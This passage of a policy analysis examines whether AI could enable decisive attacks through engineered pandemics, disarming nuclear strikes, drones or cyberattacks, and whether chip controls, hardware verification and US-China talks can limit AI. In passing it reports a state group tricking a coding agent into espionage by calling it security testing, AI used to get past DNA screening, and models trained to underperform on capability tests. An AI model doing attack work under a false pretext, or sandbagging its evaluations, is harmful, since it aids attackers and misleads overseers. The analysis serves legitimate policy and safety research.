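A pandemic or a nuclear war would cause deaths that cannot be undone, unlike the loss of hospital records that have a backup. An engineered disease and a strike that disarms a nuclear power are therefore the known attacks that could come closest to what the instability argument requires. Researchers have tested in experiments whether AI helps people do laboratory biology. Nobody can run an equivalent experiment on nuclear war, so the evidence there is mostly reasoning about how governments would respond.

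### Why many analysts think biology favours attack

Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and add that AI may increase it. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, who wrote the study, compared attackers and defenders in five respects. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises them:

| Difference | Who gains | Why |
|---|---|---|
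| Speed | Attackers | A disease spreads exponentially, while people must discover, test, approve, make and distribute a vaccine |
| Cost | Attackers | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions |
| Range of threats | Attackers | More than 1,500 known pathogens infect humans, and an attacker needs only one |
| Tolerance of failure | Attackers | An attacker can try again, but one missed attack could be catastrophic |
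| Access to tools and knowledge | Defenders | Governments, universities and companies have more money and can work openly |

The last row may matter more than the other four. RAND (2024) attributes the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attack to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium it used. If a lack of expertise has protected the public so far, AI that supplies expertise could remove that protection even if nothing else becomes easier.

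RAND also estimates that a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against it could cost over $1 billion to develop. By Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, attack would have an advantage of 10,000 to one. This exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because the laboratory already has trained staff and equipment, and one vaccine protects against everyone who might release the same virus. A rich government can also raise $1 billion more easily than most would-be attackers can get access to a laboratory.

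Defenders are limited more by time than by money. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) points out that microbes can spread widely before anyone has a countermeasure, and that defenders have to work safely while attackers don't. A vaccine must not harm the people who take it, so testing takes months even when the design takes days. Some diseases still have no vaccine, including HIV, despite more than 40 years of research.

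*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. In computer security, a defender whose AI finds every flaw the attacker's AI can find can repair them all, whereas a defender in biology may know exactly what the attacker has made and still have no cure.

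In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon worries somewhat more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about governments, which retaliation can deter. Small groups have found it hard to produce and deliver a biological agent in large quantities, but a disease that spreads from person to person would remove much of that difficulty. Fearon considers it obvious that if everyone could make such a disease, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try to release it.

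### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of whether AI helps untrained people in a laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

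The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them the techniques. They had five tasks, and the main measure was how many people completed the three central ones, which together served as a harmless model of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

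Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

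The trial had only nine successes, too few to show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

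The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. It also measured how often people succeed when they try, whereas AI might affect how many people try. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, so that the chance of at least one success is about 10%. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 13%, and if it makes each attempt 2.6 times as likely, to 23%. If AI instead encourages ten times as many people to try, without making any of them more skilful, the chance rises to 63%.

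### What developers say about newer models

Written tests give a more worrying picture than the laboratory trial. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that existing models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Hong's results suggest that good guidance is not enough for most beginners, who may lack the practical skill to follow it or may not recognise a wrong answer.

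The trial ended in August 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in July. In its later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help people make known weapons and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of the higher threshold. This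 is a firmer statement about known weapons than companies made in 2025, when they added safeguards because they could not rule out such help.

These are the developer's judgements of its own products. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, asks Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests for the higher threshold, run more tests with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. Repeating Hong's trial with 2026 models would be especially useful because it would show whether the gap between knowing how to do the work and being able to do it has narrowed.

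Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to approved users and puts biological safeguards on the version it sells to the public. These measures work only while nobody offers an equally capable model without them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models are about a year or less behind the best private ones, and users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. If biological skills follow the same pattern, a model as helpful as Mythos 5 could be available to anyone by mid-2027. Specialised biological AI tools have even less protection. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

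### What defence costs and how fast it works

Defenders can try to stop an attacker from obtaining materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. According to The Washington Times (2025), a Microsoft team used AI to get past existing biosecurity checks and then fixed the problem. The bioengineer Drew Endy is not sure whether it will be easier for AI to design a harmful biological function or to detect one that nobody has seen before.

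*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) therefore recommends several layers of defence, including checks on the records that accompany DNA orders, enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and better monitoring for outbreaks. It also recommends better ways of tracing a disease to its source. Better tracing would help deter calculating attackers, who now have some chance of passing off an attack as a natural outbreak. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND proposal to give only legitimate scientists access to the biological data that are easiest to misuse. Most biological data are now open, and restricting some of them could slow vaccine research.

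Once a disease is spreading, the outcome depends on how soon a vaccine is ready and how fast infections grow in the meantime. Researchers designed Covid vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but it took about 11 months to get the first fully tested one authorised. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days. The table assumes that 100 people are infected when work on the vaccine begins and that infections keep doubling at the same rate.

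| Time until a vaccine is ready | Infections double every week | Infections double every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 330 days | Nearly everyone | About 1.2 billion |
| 100 days | About 2 million | About 14,000 |

A faster vaccine and slower spread do far more good together than separately. Masks, air filters and isolation can slow an outbreak before anyone has identified the germ, and early detection lets vaccine work start while fewer people are infected. But the target for having a vaccine ready to use is 100 days, and factories would still have to make billions of doses.

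Defences that work against many pathogens also weaken the comparison between a $100,000 virus and a $1 billion vaccine. If a reusable mask cost $20, buying one for each of about 340 million Americans would cost about $7 billion, and the masks would work against many airborne diseases. *Bioweapons*, an unsigned online overview, reports that a type of ultraviolet lamp can inactivate over 95% of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms without harming people. These lamps would be very useful if they worked as well in ordinary buildings as in tests.

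Governments have mostly not put these defences in place, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence of how well such measures would work against threats that involve AI. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* quotes Amodei, who agrees that attack has the advantage in biology but thinks future technology could conceivably change this. Biology may therefore be very dangerous for the next several years even if it becomes safer in the long run.

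### Whether AI could end nuclear retaliation

Second-strike capability now depends on submarines hidden in the oceans, mobile land-based launchers, and the lack of a missile defence that can reliably stop a large attack. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that AI could locate and destroy the submarines and launchers, or make missile defence work.

Fearon doubts that any government could be confident of success. Suppose a country has 100 hidden nuclear weapons, and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the chance for each weapon is 99.9%, the chance of destroying all of them is about 90%. That is still below the 92% needed to justify attacking a rival able to retaliate, given the payoffs used earlier. The attacker would also have to trust its estimate of these chances without testing the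 whole operation.

The defender can make the task harder by building decoys, moving its weapons at random, or keeping some submarines in large lakes that enemy submarine hunters cannot reach. A country facing a good missile defence can deliver a bomb in other ways. Fearon notes that American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Edward Geist, a researcher whom Fearon cites, argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer.

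These arguments are weaker if all the weapons share a flaw. If AI could disable the network that carries launch orders, the number of submarines would matter much less. The usual protection is an air gap, which means that critical computers aren't connected to outside networks. Weisiger (2025) writes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AI has no reliable way around an air gap. But the Stuxnet worm reached isolated computers in Iran, probably on portable drives that people carried in, so an air gap's protection depends on the people who work behind it. Fearon accepts that he has no answer to an AI that could control or blackmail those people at will, although he thinks such an AI would create even bigger problems.

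Disabling a command network might also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Weisiger thinks rational leaders would almost never attempt such an attack, because hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them and one surviving weapon could do intolerable damage.

Fearon's reply shows that a nuclear power could probably preserve its deterrent, but the countermeasures are also dangerous. Spreading weapons more widely makes theft and accidents harder to prevent. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state might automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with a system called "dead hand". Countermeasures also take time to build, as would the attacker's submarine trackers and interceptors. Whether the countermeasures are ready in time therefore depends largely on whether the defender notices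 the attacker's systems early.

In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can really do. If Fearon is right, convincing governments that their weapons are safe could therefore prevent a war.

Even a huge economic and military lead might gain a country little against a nuclear power. Fearon compares ordinary war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

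This protects only the nine nuclear powers and any allies they would risk nuclear war to defend. Other countries would have to rely on conventional defence.

### What drones have done in Ukraine

The use of drones in recent wars is the best available evidence on cheap, partly automated weapons. Drones helped Ukraine stop Russian advances, but they helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. Fearon treats both countries as early adopters that used a new weapon well, like Germany with tanks in 1940, so neither war proves that drones favour attack or defence.

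Fearon nevertheless expects AI to favour defence on land, because troops have to cross open ground to take territory, and better surveillance and aiming make this more dangerous. Cheap drones could also make it affordable to cover a whole front, which favours the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasion.

Both sides in Ukraine have also learned to counter drones with electronic jamming and simple nets. Weisiger concludes that any weapon giving one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army has to keep replacing its drones. A country with better AI might therefore lose to one with more factories.

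The balance looks different for attacks far behind the front. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed or damaged bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. The operation shows that a cheap attack can hit part of a nuclear force if the aircraft are parked in known places. It did not threaten Russia's submarines or mobile missiles, so it also supports Fearon's advice to hide and disperse weapons.

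The war is weaker evidence about fully autonomous weapons, because people have controlled most of the drones. Weisiger accepts that swarms acting faster than humans could overwhelm a local defence. He expects the largest gains against armies that have not adapted, and much smaller gains against a modern opponent.

AI could also make commanders less willing to attack. Fearon points out that if both sides can hack military systems, neither knows whether its own equipment will work when needed. Complicated operations become riskier for everyone, which could slightly favour peace. The effect would reverse if only one side could find and remove the other's hidden software.

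### Weapons nobody has thought of

The arguments so far concern weapons people can already describe. Herd and others fear that a superintelligence would invent something entirely new. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go, because for every defence he proposes, someone can imagine an AI that defeats it. If anything physics allows is a serious threat, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI research everywhere. Racing to get such power first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

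He suggests some limits that would apply to any intelligence. It could not break the laws of physics, predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private, or reliably forecast a war that depends on countless unknown details. It would also need factories, supplies and people to turn a design into a working weapon, and these take time and may be visible. Weisiger adds that Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended in disaster. A superintelligence might have found the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed.

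These limits leave a lot of room for surprises. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later, the United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons. Someone in 1900 who listed every known weapon and found a defence against each would have been wrong to feel safe. Rendall and colleagues quote MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If a normal century produces one or two weapons that nobody foresaw, such a decade might produce as many and leave a tenth of the time to adapt.

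The same history partly supports Fearon. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme surprise of the twentieth century, yet the United States had a monopoly on them for four years without taking over the world. An unknown weapon would have to be easier to use than nuclear weapons, or leave its victims less able to respond, to produce the result Herd fears. An accelerated decade could also produce unknown defences, although someone would have to build them before the attack.

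The possibility of unknown weapons is a good reason to prepare, but a poor reason to start a war or seize a monopoly. The burden of proof should depend on the proposed action. Suppose a preventive attack on a rival's AI project has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. If an unknown weapon would be about as bad as that war, the attack makes sense only if it cuts the risk from such weapons by more than ten percentage points. Nobody can show this for a weapon they cannot describe. Watching for large hidden factories or keeping more nuclear weapons out of reach would do much less harm, so a small chance of a surprise may be enough to justify either.

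### Attacks that are cheap, decisive and unstoppable together

The candidates for the attack that the instability argument needs compare as follows:

| Attack | Cheap? | Decisive? | Unstoppable? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Possibly, for people with skills and a laboratory | Could kill enormous numbers, but would not give the attacker control | Unclear, as defences exist but few are in place | Cost estimates, past outbreaks and one large trial |
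| Disarming nuclear strike | No | Yes, if it destroyed almost every weapon | Probably not, if the target adapts in time | Reasoning about countermeasures |
| Drone attack | Yes | Not against a well-prepared army so far | No | Recent wars |
| Cyberattack | Increasingly | Not so far | Rarely, and victims can usually recover | Tests and real intrusions |
| Unknown weapon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Past surprises only |

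An engineered pandemic comes closest to being a threat that AI helps attackers carry out and that no affordable defence could contain. There is fairly strong evidence that attack is cheaper and faster than the response, and moderate evidence that AI helps attackers, though the latter may already understate what 2026 models can do. The evidence that no affordable defence could contain such a disease is weak, because governments have never deployed the proposed defences together on a large scale. Mirror life would be even harder to contain, but nobody has made it.

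A pandemic would also be a poor way to take over the world, because it would threaten the attackers and their supporters too. A takeover would require something more like a disarming strike, which takes years of preparation and the resources of a powerful state. Small groups might be able to carry out some of the attacks that people can now describe, but not the ones that could put someone in power.

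## Whether limits on AI development can hold

A dominant authority and a treaty both fail if outsiders can build or obtain dangerous AI. Stopping them is hard because building a system with a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, and finished systems are easy to copy.

### Why a given capability keeps getting cheaper

Better designs, data and training methods keep reducing the computation needed for an equally good model, to about a third each year on the estimate behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The time before someone with a smaller budget can catch up is then:

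years = log(first cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

If the first company to reach some dangerous capability spends $1 billion on computing power, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before a small firm with $1 million can reach it too. That takes about 6.3 years if the cost falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long it takes for other budgets and rates.

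| Computation needed falls each year to | $10 million budget | $1 million budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13.3 years |
| A third | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| A tenth | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |

If chips also get cheaper, so that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before, the small firm in the middle row waits 4.8 years instead of 6.3.

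Nobody knows whether the rate will stay near a third. A ban on the relevant research might slow it, and moving from the middle row to the top row would delay the small firm by almost four years. AI that does AI research could speed it up, moving it towards the bottom row.

Meanwhile, the cost of the most advanced models is rising by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). If a leading model costs $1 billion and that cost grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a new leading model would cost about $39 billion after four years, while matching the original model's capability would cost about $12 million. An authority could therefore stay ahead for a long time and still be unable to keep any particular capability from others. Its lead would protect people if the more capable side usually wins, but would protect them much less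 from a pathogen that someone could make with help from a four-year-old model.

### How quickly finished models spread

Most people who want a dangerous model will not train one, because they can download somebody else's. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of leading closed models, whose safeguards they had turned off. Woodward and Rogoyski give these results:

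| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Known browser-engine flaws for which the model built the most severe kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

In April, Mythos Preview was the only model that had finished what appears to be the same simulation. An open model finished it about three months later, but far less reliably than closed models could by then. That may be why estimates of the overall gap between open and closed models range from a few months to about a year.

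Poor reliability gives little protection when attempts are cheap. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one full attempt at a similar simulated attack costs about £65 with the leading public models. If Kimi K3's attempts cost the same and each had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 of them would cost £1,300 and have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But real networks may have staff who notice the first attempt, and the centre found current models fairly easy to detect.

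The weights of closed models can also be stolen. A thief pays for a break-in instead of a training run, so the waiting times in the first table no longer apply. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and someone posted them online about a week later.

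A developer can also copy much of a model's skill without its weights, by training another model on its answers to a very large number of questions. This is called distillation, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are. It can prevent distillation by not selling the model, but then most defenders can't use the model either.

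Some attackers do not need a copy of a model's weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its commercial coding agent for espionage. The group had told the agent that the work was defensive security testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few of them. Keeping the weights secret did not stop this, but it let Anthropic see the attack, which it could not have done if the group had used a downloaded model.

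### Controls on chips, data centres and cloud services

Advanced chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that very few factories can make. Large data centres are hard to hide, and cloud companies know at least something about who rents their machines. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. The two governments could therefore supervise most of that computing power if they agreed to.

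So far they have used these controls against each other. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the H200, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes as second-tier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, and he thought the country was probably many years behind.

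For years the rules had a large gap, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese firms. The company is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

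Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required suppliers to get a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre worldwide that they know will give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk of diversion. Data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users.

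The threshold for "significant" equals about 760 Nvidia H100s. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40% of its maximum), 760 could do as much computation as went into DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. The threshold applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a customer might also stay below it by renting at several unconnected sites. The same rule formally removed an export control on model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025. American policy now relies more heavily on chip controls, although weights are much easier to move.

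It is difficult to tell how much the controls have achieved. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues used, five times as much computing power is worth about 18 months of algorithmic progress (3^1.5 is about 5.2). *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) cites estimates that American laboratories are only 6 to 12 months ahead. It also claims, without giving a source, that most of China's computing power comes from smuggled or remotely accessed American chips. If that is right, China has largely got around the controls, and closing the gaps could still make a large difference. Good Chinese research and distillation would also explain a short lead. Without the controls, American laboratories might have had no lead.

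### Checking what chips are doing

The American controls restrict who gets chips. A treaty would also need a way to check what its members do with the chips they already have. A register would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. Inspectors could then count the chips and check the owner's account of what they were used for against electricity use and computer records.

Inspectors would have to account for a country's computing very accurately. A country with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ useful operations a month. The draft treaty's ceiling for one training run is 10²⁴, so inspectors who could account for 99% of the month's work might still miss a run as large as the ceiling. They would also have to look closely at the work, which companies and armies do not want rivals to see.

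*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware to check compliance with limits on computation. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor. Everything going in or out would pass through this processor, which would keep a record and sign statements about that record with a secret key. The processors in a data centre could combine their records to confirm that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase the key and could also destroy the chip.

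The device could enforce rules as well as check them. It might require a licence for large training runs, block use outside an approved location, or allow a model to run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. The processor would stop the chip if the owner did not install regular updates, perhaps every three months. The owner alone could set the rules, or a group of states could set them jointly.

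Some AI chips can already encrypt the data they work on and prove certain facts about their configuration, although in April 2025 this did not yet work across several chips at once. The enclosure is harder to build because it has to resist tampering by a government that owns the building and can take as long as it likes. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they describe this level of security as a goal and expect early versions to fall short of it. They also consider testing a model's abilities a very difficult open problem when its developer may have trained it to do badly on the test.

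Old chips would remain a problem even if the device worked perfectly. If the world's computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the device, chips without it provide only an eighth of the total after three years. But the old chips all still exist, and better algorithms let them do more than they can today. An agreement would have to confiscate those chips, put them under guard, or wait for them to wear out.

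### What a small project could do unnoticed

The draft treaty would let people keep chips equivalent to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. These need about 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply, and can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, a fifth of the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. If algorithms improve threefold each year, however, in about 18 months 2 × 10²³ operations will achieve what 10²⁴ achieve today. A hidden group could then start training and, a year later, have a model as capable as the best one now permitted.

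Running a finished model takes even less computing power than training one. A compressed copy of Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of 18 H100s, only slightly more than the treaty allows, and smaller models run on far fewer. A ban on new training runs also leaves existing models in circulation, with any dangerous capabilities they already have.

A small group could run a few copies of a capable model, but not the thousands that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine doing AI research around the clock. A project with 100,000 chips would need well over 100 megawatts of power, and probably only a state could supply that much in secret. Limits on hardware should therefore delay rapid self-improvement for longer than they delay the use of AI to plan a biological attack or write malware. Herd's hidden attacker would have to start with a small stock of chips and build factories to make the rest.

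### The June 2026 directive and its effects abroad

The United States has also tried to restrict finished models directly. In mid-June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, according to GovCon Wire, so it turned both models off for everyone.

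On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

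The directive stopped access within days, which was possible only because one company held the weights. The same order could not have recalled Kimi K3 once people had downloaded it. The episode lasted about two weeks and ended with promises by the company, so it provides little evidence about whether a government could maintain such a restriction for years against commercial and diplomatic pressure.

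It also gave other countries a reason to avoid depending on American models. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and some might have been using the models for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access, build their own capacity to run models, and keep open-weight models in reserve. These steps are sensible for each state, but together they would put more capable AI beyond the reach of the next directive.

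### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After the first, in Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", their agreed term for AI. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The next exchange was due by November.

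The American government immediately set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said dialogue must not drift towards global governance and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Within days, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

In the same week, Trump and six American companies signed a separate, voluntary agreement, which newspapers call an accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by the companies' boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). China is not a party to it. Mahmood criticises the accord for leaving out autonomous weapons and for not legally compelling the companies to act.

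According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at the second summit, in Shenzhen in November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Even if perfectly enforced, the pledge would not address the instability argument, in which a human orders an obedient AI to attack. But it could help prevent a war that starts when a machine misreads a radar signal. The incident channel might also stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack.

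As reported, none of these commitments limits how capable a model either country may build, requires chips to be registered or allows inspections. The dispute over chips also continued throughout, with Washington issuing its rule on remote access in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

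Mahmood writes that some American policymakers want to extend the lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating, so that Beijing would settle for fear of a worse deal later. At the threefold annual rate, a two-year lead is worth about nine times as much computing power; the American advantage in 2025 was fivefold. Mahmood doubts the plan because past arms treaties were between equals or came after one side decided it could not win. The policymakers hope China will decide that it cannot win. But a growing lead creates the commitment problem that Fearon describes, since China would have to trust a rival that expected to need its cooperation less every year.

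### How long limits could last, and who would enforce them

Chip controls and inspections could plausibly keep a new and expensive capability from small groups for several years, provided nobody steals or publishes a model that has it. The limit Scher and colleagues propose might delay the capability for longer by stopping even the first developer from reaching it. Neither would work indefinitely at a fixed level of enforcement because, as Toner argues, inspectors have to watch more people as costs fall.

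Suppose that ten organisations can afford a capability today, that its cost falls threefold each year, and that each such fall triples the number that can afford it. Inspectors would have to watch about 2,400 organisations after five years and about 590,000 after ten. The first ten are huge companies and governments, which can accommodate auditors in their data centres. The last few hundred thousand would include small businesses and private individuals, and supervising them would begin to resemble the surveillance that Bostrom describes.

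Enforcement can concentrate power well before then. In June a single government department cut off users worldwide from two models without needing the consent of those users' governments. Whoever controlled the updates in a hardware scheme could stop most of the world's advanced chips. Requiring several states to approve each change, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, would make it harder for one state to abuse this power, but would not protect anyone if all of them agreed to abuse it.

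This power, like the treaty council's, is still narrower than that of a ruler with the only superintelligence, because it depends on staff who can refuse orders. The danger grows mainly if governments insist on keeping the same capability out of reach forever. They could instead lift each restriction once people have a defence against what it was meant to prevent, and move the inspectors to newer, more expensive systems, which fewer organisations can build.

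Each temporary limit would lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer, but it would be enough only if the defence were ready before the buffer ended. If nobody had learned to stop a particular attack by then, governments would have to choose between letting the limit lapse and inspecting home computers.
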